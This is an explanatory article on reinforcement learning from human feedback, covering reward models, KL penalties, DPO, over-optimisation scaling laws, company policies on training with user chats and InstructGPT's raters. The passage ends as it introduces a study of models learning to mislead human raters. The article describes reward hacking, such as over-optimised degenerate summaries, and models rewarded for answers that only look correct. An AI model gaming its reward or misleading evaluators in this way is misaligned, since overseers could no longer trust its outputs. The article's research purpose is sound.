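# Reinforcement learning from human rankings of chatbot answers, and what models learn from their users' feedback

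## How a ranking of answers becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. For chatbots, most of these judgements are comparisons, in which someone reads two or more answers to the same request and marks which is better. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's language model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Some judges are raters, whom a company pays to apply written guidelines. Others are users, who may click a thumbs-up while using the chatbot for their own purposes.

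Researchers developed the method because success is often hard to specify. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. A programmer can easily supply one for a game that keeps score, but nobody has a formula for how tactful an email is. People can still say which of two emails they prefer. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups of researchers independently proposed learning from such preferences in 2011. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Researchers later applied it to language models, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous.

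After its first training, on internet text, a language model just continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Lambert thinks RLHF mostly shapes style in the broad sense of warmth, format and small preferences that are hard to quantify. Other stages of training teach the question-and-answer format, or reward correct solutions in fields where a program can check them.

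### From a ranking to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the sequence that became standard. Its model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters first write good answers to a set of prompts (the messages people type into a chatbot), and the developer trains the language model to imitate those answers. Raters then rank several of the model's own answers to each prompt. The developer uses those rankings to train a separate model, the reward model, to give any answer a score. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more of the kind of answer that scores well. The developer can collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

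Suppose a rater ranks three answers to the same prompt, with A first, B second and C last. This ranking gives three preference pairs (A over B, A over C and B over C), each consisting of two answers to the prompt and a label for the better one. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so rankings are an efficient way to collect preferences. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. A rater who thought A was excellent and the others terrible would give the same ranking as a rater who could barely tell the three apart.

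The usual way from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of a contest between two items. As Lambert presents it, each answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that A wins is A's share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap counts: adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction as it was, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing on its own.

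The reward model is normally itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer together. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which for each preference pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

with natural logarithms. The loss is close to zero when the better answer scores far higher, 0.69 when the two scores tie, and larger still when they stand in the wrong order. Say the reward model currently gives A, B and C the scores 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5.

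| Pair | Gap in score | Predicted chance that the rater's choice wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| A over C | 1.7 | 85% | 0.17 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 71% | 0.34 |

The average loss is about 0.29. If the rater had ranked the answers in reverse order, the same scores would have produced an average loss of 1.43. Each training step changes the reward model slightly to lower the loss. The pressure to widen the gap between two scores equals one minus the chance the model gave to the rater's preference. It is 0.31 for A over B but only 0.15 for A over C, which the model already ranks correctly by a wider margin. Lambert reports that developers usually train on the data only once, because further passes make the model fit the quirks of the particular pairs.

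Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation, but it can't capture everything about raters' preferences. It gives each answer exactly one strength, so if raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit them. A developer also can't tell from the scores whether raters are divided or indifferent. If 60% of raters firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, the best-fitting scores are the same as if every rater wavered and picked A six times out of ten.

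Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers can test a separate reward model in isolation and use it to train the policy on material that no human has labelled. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model to score every answer.

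### From scores to a changed model

In RLHF the language model under training goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. The simplest goal would be the highest possible average reward. A policy that reached it would give the top-scoring answer every time, and the top-scoring answer may well be an odd one of a kind that no rater ever saw, where the reward model's score is little better than a guess. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

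objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. β (beta) sets the penalty per unit of divergence, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

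This objective has an exact solution, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) states in the form

policy(answer) ∝ reference(answer) × exp(reward(answer) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible answers, usually written Z, gives a probability distribution, here called the target. The proof rearranges the objective into β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ target). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means the policy equals the target.

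Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to a question of taste, 40% prefer answer B, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. With plenty of data, the gap between the two answers' rewards approaches the value where sigmoid(gap) = 0.6, which is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. The trained policy's odds of giving A rather than B are then exp(0.405 / β), or 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| β | How often the trained policy gives answer A |
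|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At β = 1 the policy happens to reproduce the split among the raters. At β = 0.1 the odds favour A by roughly 58 to 1, so the answer that two raters in five preferred appears about once in 59 tries. Moving A from 50% to 98% raises the average reward by 0.20 and adds a divergence of 0.61. At β = 1 the penalty for that move is 0.61, three times the gain in reward. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.06, well below the gain. So a mild majority preference can become near-uniform behaviour even if no rater held a strong opinion.

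More ratings would not fix this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* distinguishes the error caused by limited data and imperfect training from the difference created by the objective itself, and measures both by the chance that two independently sampled answers match. That chance is 52% for the 60/40 split. For the policy at β = 0.1 it is 97%, and unlimited data would not change it. The paper does not claim that preference training always narrows the range of answers, since the outcome depends on the reward, the reference model and the human distribution used for comparison. For example, if the reference model gave A only 20% of the time, the policy would give A 27% of the time at β = 1, well below the 60% in the human split, and 94% of the time at β = 0.1.

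Researchers disagree somewhat about how well the KL penalty keeps a policy from collapsing onto a few answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under the penalty every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is formally true, but a policy that gives one answer 98% of the time also satisfies the theorem, and the same paper notes that the policy concentrates on the best-scored options as the penalty weakens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. On this account, the penalty only counteracts the pressure toward collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully.

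*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further for the special case of rewards that are either right or wrong. When a model cannot match the ideal target exactly, as is usually the case in practice, a small β favours policies that put almost all their probability on a handful of correct answers, and much of the original model's variety disappears. This is a qualitative prediction, and it does not automatically carry over to human preference scores, which are graded, though the 60/40 calculation points in the same direction.

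A low β also leads to over-optimisation, in which the policy trains so hard on the learned score that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

### Training methods that use the same judgements

Developers can't compute the best policy directly from its formula, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. They use several methods to approximate that policy or a similar one.

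Policy-gradient training is the classic reinforcement learning method. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes that answer more probable if the score (less the KL penalty) beats a baseline and less probable if it falls short. Training consists of millions of these small adjustments. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version that limits how much a single update can change the policy. Because the policy keeps producing new answers, it can find kinds of answers, both good and bad, that no rater has compared.

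Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β × log(policy(answer) / reference(answer)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In a preference pair that shared term cancels. One can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train on the pairs directly:

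loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log ratio(better) − log ratio(worse)])

where "log ratio" is the logarithm of policy probability over reference probability. DPO aims at the same optimum as the penalised objective, provided that its assumptions about preferences hold. In the 60/40 example it arrives at the same place: β times the log-odds of A must equal 0.405, so at β = 0.1 the policy again gives A 98% of the time. Dropping the reward model does nothing to protect the minority's answer.

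Thumbs data fit neither scheme very well, because a user normally sees one answer and clicks up, down or, most often, nothing, which leaves no pair to compare. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs only a good or bad label for each answer. It compares the same implied reward that DPO uses with a baseline, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. Training then pushes the rewards of answers labelled good above the baseline and those of answers labelled bad below it. Developers can weight the two labels differently, which helps when one kind of click far outnumbers the other.

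Rejection sampling is the simplest of these methods. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the highest-scoring answer as if a person had written it as an example to imitate. The method has no β, but the number of attempts has a similar effect. If the policy gives A and B equally often and A scores higher, the best of two attempts is A 75% of the time, and the best of six is A 98% of the time. The size of the gap between their scores doesn't matter, so the result would still be 98% if raters preferred A only 51 to 49, provided the reward model ranked A first.

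### How users reach training

The judges described so far could all have been paid raters. Ordinary users influence a model in four ways, only some of which they would recognise as giving an opinion.

Users' prompts determine which requests the model is trained to answer. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, raters judged the answers, but most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Customers there saw a recurring notice that the company could use their data for training.

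Users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, can serve as labels for KTO or as data for a reward model. The text of their conversations provides more information. A developer can train on it directly, give it to raters, or infer the user's judgement of an answer from their next message, such as "no, that's wrong".

A/B tests are unusual because no individual click changes the model's parameters. The company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a model, compares what they do, and releases the version with the better results. But a company that does this at every release is still selecting models for their effect on users' behaviour, and no KL penalty applies to the choice.

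Companies' stated policies on training with users' conversations differ mainly in the default setting. ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to the version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* online in August 2026. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, through a setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Turning it off excludes only new conversations from training.

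Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists the user's permission as one ground for training on chats and coding sessions with its chatbot Claude. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic asked users for this permission in August 2025 and required an answer by 28 September if they wanted to keep using Claude. Even without permission, if Anthropic's systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company may use it to train models for its safeguards team.

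Google may train generative models on people's chats with Gemini, its chatbot, while the Keep Activity setting is on, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying FAQ. Human reviewers also read some of the chats, assess whether Gemini's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. These reviewers do much the same job as InstructGPT's raters, using real users' conversations. If a user turns Keep Activity off, Google does not train on their future chats unless they send feedback. The setting does not govern Google's use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

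Meta offers users the least choice. It says it draws on people's interactions with its AI features on a rolling basis, and that labels on its training data may include human ratings. Its page on training data lists no way to refuse. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that the Facebook privacy policy of December 2025 counts prompts, responses and feedback to the AI among the information Meta collects, and adds developing Meta's AI to the purposes for which it is used. Meta revised its privacy policy again with effect from 23 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such changes. People in Europe and the United Kingdom can object through a form, according to Meta's *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that users outside Brazil and Europe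 had no opt-out, though Meta said it would leave deleted conversations out of future training, and this may still be largely true.

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rating an answer overrides a user's choice to opt out of training. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's identity. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback. Many people who click the button probably think they are rating a single answer.

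OpenAI and Google exclude temporary chats from model training, and Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude. Unlike consumers' chats, business customers' data is excluded by default. OpenAI trains on it only if they opt in, and Anthropic trains only on feedback that they choose to report and data they otherwise allow it to use, according to the commercial-products edition of its *Is my data used for model training?*

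The training-data pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not mention A/B tests, but that is not evidence that the companies don't run them. Google's notice comes closest. It lists "measure performance" among its purposes, and its answers on European law mention metrics of how people use Gemini. Google also keeps some data, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until that person deletes their whole account. The companies' pages describe the data used in training, but companies use A/B tests to decide what to release to the public, so the settings that control the use of conversations do not clearly cover these tests.

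## Paid rankings: the summarisation experiments and InstructGPT

Before OpenAI trained a general assistant on rankings, it tried the method on the narrower task of summarising Reddit posts. People often add a short summary to long posts, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), so the researchers had many human summaries to train models on and compare their output with. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Most of their work used language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

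The researchers needed human judgements because ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, was poor. It scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a human-written one. When both summaries came from a model trained only by imitation, raters preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from the models trained on rankings, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

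Raters' preferences can also be a poor measure of quality. In a 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues, raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the post, and the model copied heavily, but the researchers thought the results were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore supervised their raters closely. They hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. New raters practised on a shared set of examples, and the researchers explained their own choices for some of them. The team kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Raters also wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean before seeing the post, because someone who has read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous.

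The project produced 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from the ranking-trained models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about five points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model's adjusted win rate against the human summaries was still about 65%.

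Beating these human summaries is less impressive than it sounds, because raters were told to judge how well a summary served someone who would never read the post, and Reddit posters don't necessarily write their TL;DRs for that reader. Raters gave full marks for overall quality to only 23% of the posters' summaries, compared with 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained by imitation and 45% of those from the one trained on rankings. Imitation roughly reproduced the quality of the human examples. Training on rankings could improve on them because people can recognise a good summary without having written one.

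The experiment can't show that comparisons are the best use of raters' time, though. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford an equally large set of carefully written summaries to train another model on. Some of the gain may have come from the amount of well-supervised human work they paid for, rather than from the use of comparisons.

### Where the gains stop

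Stiennon and colleagues also tested how strongly they could optimise against a reward model. They took an earlier version of their reward model, trained a series of policies against it with different KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the results with the human summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that raters would like them more. Eventually the relation reversed, and raters were less likely to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored higher.

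One of these policies reached a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, whereas the project's two final models stopped at 18 and 14. It summarised a post about a landlord who had not fixed a fridge for a month as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by a misspelt plea for help. Its summaries of posts about taking up gymnastics and about a colleague who watched Netflix all day were much the same, and in both someone again "stubbornly postponees" something. No rater would choose these summaries, but they were well outside the fairly narrow range that the reward model had learned from.

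The researchers found a smaller flaw by having people improve summaries with minimal edits. When an edit shortened the summary, other human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against that reward model would earn extra reward for length that readers did not want.

Mapping this decline with human raters is expensive, since every point on the curve needs many new comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and optimised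 policies against the proxies. Because they could compute the gold score of any answer with very little compute, they could track both the gold and proxy scores throughout.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, as in rejection sampling but without any further training. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, usually with no KL penalty. In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R as the gold score measured from where it began, the curves that fitted were

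best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. For example, α might be 1 and β 0.1 in the first formula.

| d | KL divergence (d²) | True quality R |
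|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at d = α/2β, which is 5 here, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is 10. Beyond that, the model is worse than it was before optimisation. Much of the benefit comes early, with the first two units of d adding 1.6 points and the next three only 0.9.

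These values of α and β are only for illustration. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would mean choosing among about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 answers, or d of about 3.2, and the formula they had fitted on runs of up to 1,000 answers predicted the results well. With β = 0.2, the peak moves to d = 2.5, which requires about 1,400 answers, and its height halves to 1.25.

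The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance, whatever the values of α and β. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at 1.4 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d is 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep gain, as the paper acknowledges. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a given divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

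Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in quality to answers unlike any the proxy had trained on, because simple random error in the proxy's scores would slow the gains in quality but not reverse them. Suppose the score is the true quality plus random error, both are normally distributed, and the errors vary as much as true quality does. Choosing the highest-scoring answer then partly means choosing one whose error happened to be high, but each extra point of score still brings half a point of true quality on average. Unfamiliar answers could make quality fall if, for example, longer answers were better throughout the training data and the proxy kept adding points for length well after extra length had stopped helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

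The gold model applied one standard consistently, so the labels in this experiment contained no human mistakes, changes of mood or differences of taste. The policies still over-optimised, which means careful raters can't remove the problem by themselves. The experiment's main limitation, according to the paper, is that it leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people really want. With human labels, both this gap and over-optimisation are present.

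Better reward models do help. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than guessing. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training sooner. The authors warn that this result may depend on their settings. They tried only two policy sizes, and the larger policy gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. They also thought the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the GPT-3 models they used could not do.

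Another remedy is to split the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh ratings before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning formula gains a term, βd log k. In the example with β = 0.5, four stages would raise quality at d = 2.7 from 1.4 to 3.2. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the formula is unreliable over short distances. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

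DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, can also be overoptimised. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

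How much optimisation can a given number of ratings support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The idea is that improving a policy resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of n draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log n, and comparisons reveal nothing about answers they don't cover. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by just 41%. Once K is well past log M, further optimisation can't add anything and may do harm.

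In their simplified mathematical model, this ceiling applies to any way of using the comparisons. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. More ratings therefore allow more optimisation, but at this rate relying on volume alone would soon become very expensive for a developer.

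### InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, which was unreliable at following instructions. People seldom sent it the kind of instructions needed for training, so raters wrote the first prompts themselves. Customers then tried out an early model trained on these prompts in the Playground. The team took at most 200 prompts from each customer and tested the finished models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

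About 46% of the prompts were requests for a piece of text such as a story, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English.

The raters were about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, who also did most of the evaluation. They had passed a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for people whose judgments matched their own on the first two tasks. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

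| Stage | Material | What the developer trains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | About 13,000 prompts with example answers | GPT-3, to write similar answers |
| Reward model | About 33,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | A 6-billion-parameter model, to score answers |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 customer prompts without human answers | The imitation-trained model, to earn higher scores with PPO |

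Each ranking covered up to nine answers. When the researchers split the rankings into pairs and shuffled them, one answer could appear in eight different pairs, and the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones) within a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to guide it.

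The comparison with plain GPT-3 makes the method look slightly better than it is, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Comparing InstructGPT with the model that had been through only the imitation stage is a better test of what the rankings added. The full 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat that model about 73% of the time. That is a substantial gain, especially as the reinforcement learning took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a million billion operations a second), against 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

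InstructGPT also improved on most other measures. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But it wrote less toxic text than GPT-3, by about a quarter, only when asked to be respectful. It wrote about the same amount when given no such instruction, and much more when asked to be toxic. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement.

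After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such declines an "alignment tax", since they give developers a reason to prefer the original model. They reduced the declines on all these tests by mixing in some of the original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text. The model then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still did worse on DROP, translation and a second version of SQuAD. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well, because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

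Raters liked the answers about equally with and without this remedy. The customers' prompts contained relatively few tasks of the affected kinds, so the raters seldom saw the damage. The problem showed up on the benchmarks, and a developer who relied on win rates alone might well have missed it.

### Whose idea of quality

InstructGPT learned from raters who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, who also answered the raters' questions in a shared chat room. The model had a habit of hedging. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size of the ball. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

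Customers also shaped InstructGPT through their choice of questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories about the benefits. The researchers thought it accepted false premises because few questions in the training data contained them. The customers were also an unusual group, since OpenAI admitted most of them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

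The raters' instructions also changed between training and testing. While collecting the training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The reward model had therefore learned different priorities from those used to grade the final models. The good results suggest that helpfulness seldom conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness on ordinary prompts, but they don't show what the model should do when these goals conflict.

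Even with shared instructions, raters often disagreed. Two InstructGPT raters chose the same answer about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Raters in the summarisation project agreed 72% of the time, and the project's researchers agreed with one another about as often, at 73% on the set of comparisons they used to check. If every comparison had a correct answer and raters made mistakes independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time, so about 16% of the labels would be wrong, not 27%.

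These disagreements may be slips or real differences in taste, and the distinction matters because a majority vote corrects slips but overrides minority tastes. Stiennon and colleagues have some evidence for slips. A majority of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for one rater. When researchers discussed the comparisons first, their agreement rose to about 95%, though people may give up a legitimate preference in discussion as well as correct a mistake. Summaries have a fairly clear purpose, so taste probably accounts for a larger share of disagreements over InstructGPT's stories and advice. Both projects usually collected only one judgement per item to save money, which makes it difficult to tell slips from differences in taste.

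Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had learned only the tastes of their 40 contractors. They recruited a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the original raters predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The preferences carried over to other raters, but the second group came from the same two suppliers, and the check did not include the people who had written the prompts.

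This gap matters because a rater has to guess what the user wanted from a few lines of text and never finds out whether the answer worked. A customer's interests may also differ from a user's. The InstructGPT paper gives the example of a business that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. However, paid outside raters have less reason to be flattered by an answer that agrees with the user. Lambert reports a question inspired by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, about whether people should judge the answers to their own prompts, since they may favour the answer that agrees with them.

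### What now supplements paid rankings

The three studies describe the technology of 2020 to 2022. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes learning from preferences as one part of a longer process, and people no longer supply all the preferences.

AI models now make many of the judgements. A developer gives a strong language model a prompt and two answers, asks which is better, and uses the result as a preference pair. Lambert says this began with models about as capable as GPT-4, which judged answers far more consistently than earlier models did. UltraFeedback was the first prominent dataset of this kind and helped make DPO popular. AI judgements are much cheaper than human ones, so researchers who can't afford a team of raters can experiment with them.

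AI judges don't solve over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used AI judges as their gold models, and the Gao experiment showed that a policy can score ever higher on a proxy while getting worse by the AI judge's standard. If that standard differs from what people want, the difference adds further error.

Developers don't need a judge for tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks an answer, such as the result of a calculation, and the policy gets a reward if it is right. Developers can also use checked answers to make preference pairs, with a correct solution as the better answer and an incorrect one as the worse. Another method uses an instruction that a program can verify, such as a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem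 with and without this condition, and labels the first version as the better response to the full request.

More than half of the InstructGPT prompts asked for a piece of writing or for ideas, and a program usually has nothing to check such answers against. Developers therefore combine the methods. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million example answers, most of them written by AI models, then about a million preference pairs, and finally about 10,000 prompts with checkable results. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied much more on checkable problems for its reasoning model R1. It used large-scale reinforcement learning on such problems near the beginning of its recipe and added reward models for general preferences in the last stage. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models for different kinds of task, then use them all as teachers for one final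 model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, according to Lambert.

People still contribute, but their work has changed. AI models have largely replaced them in writing example answers, except on some of the hardest problems. It is less clear whether AI can replace human preference judgements. Academic studies find that AI judgements train models about as well as human ones, yet Lambert reports that the leading companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The companies may know something the academic tests don't measure, or they may be protecting an investment, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell. People also write prompts, attempt tasks at the limit of what models can do, and establish the correct answers that benchmarks rely on.

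Paid rankings have since become a sizeable business. Lambert says a fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and the supplier first agree on detailed written instructions, and the buyer often has to throw away much of the data in the early batches. He thinks companies probably waste millions of dollars on rankings that are never used in a finished model. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT's raters, but for most current models nobody outside the company can compare what the raters were told to reward with how the chatbot behaves.

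## When raters are persuaded by wrong answers

InstructGPT's raters judged answers to other people's questions and never found out whether the answers had worked. This hardly matters for a short story, but a wrong answer to a factual question can look right, and training on raters' approval then rewards the model for looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing which answers people approved with which were correct, before and after reinforcement learning.

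The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Several people with no time limit had established the right option. In the second, from a collection of programming problems called APPS, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

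The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters that had first learned by imitation. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots' answers.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the substitute rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts. The correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63, while the correlation between human verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49.

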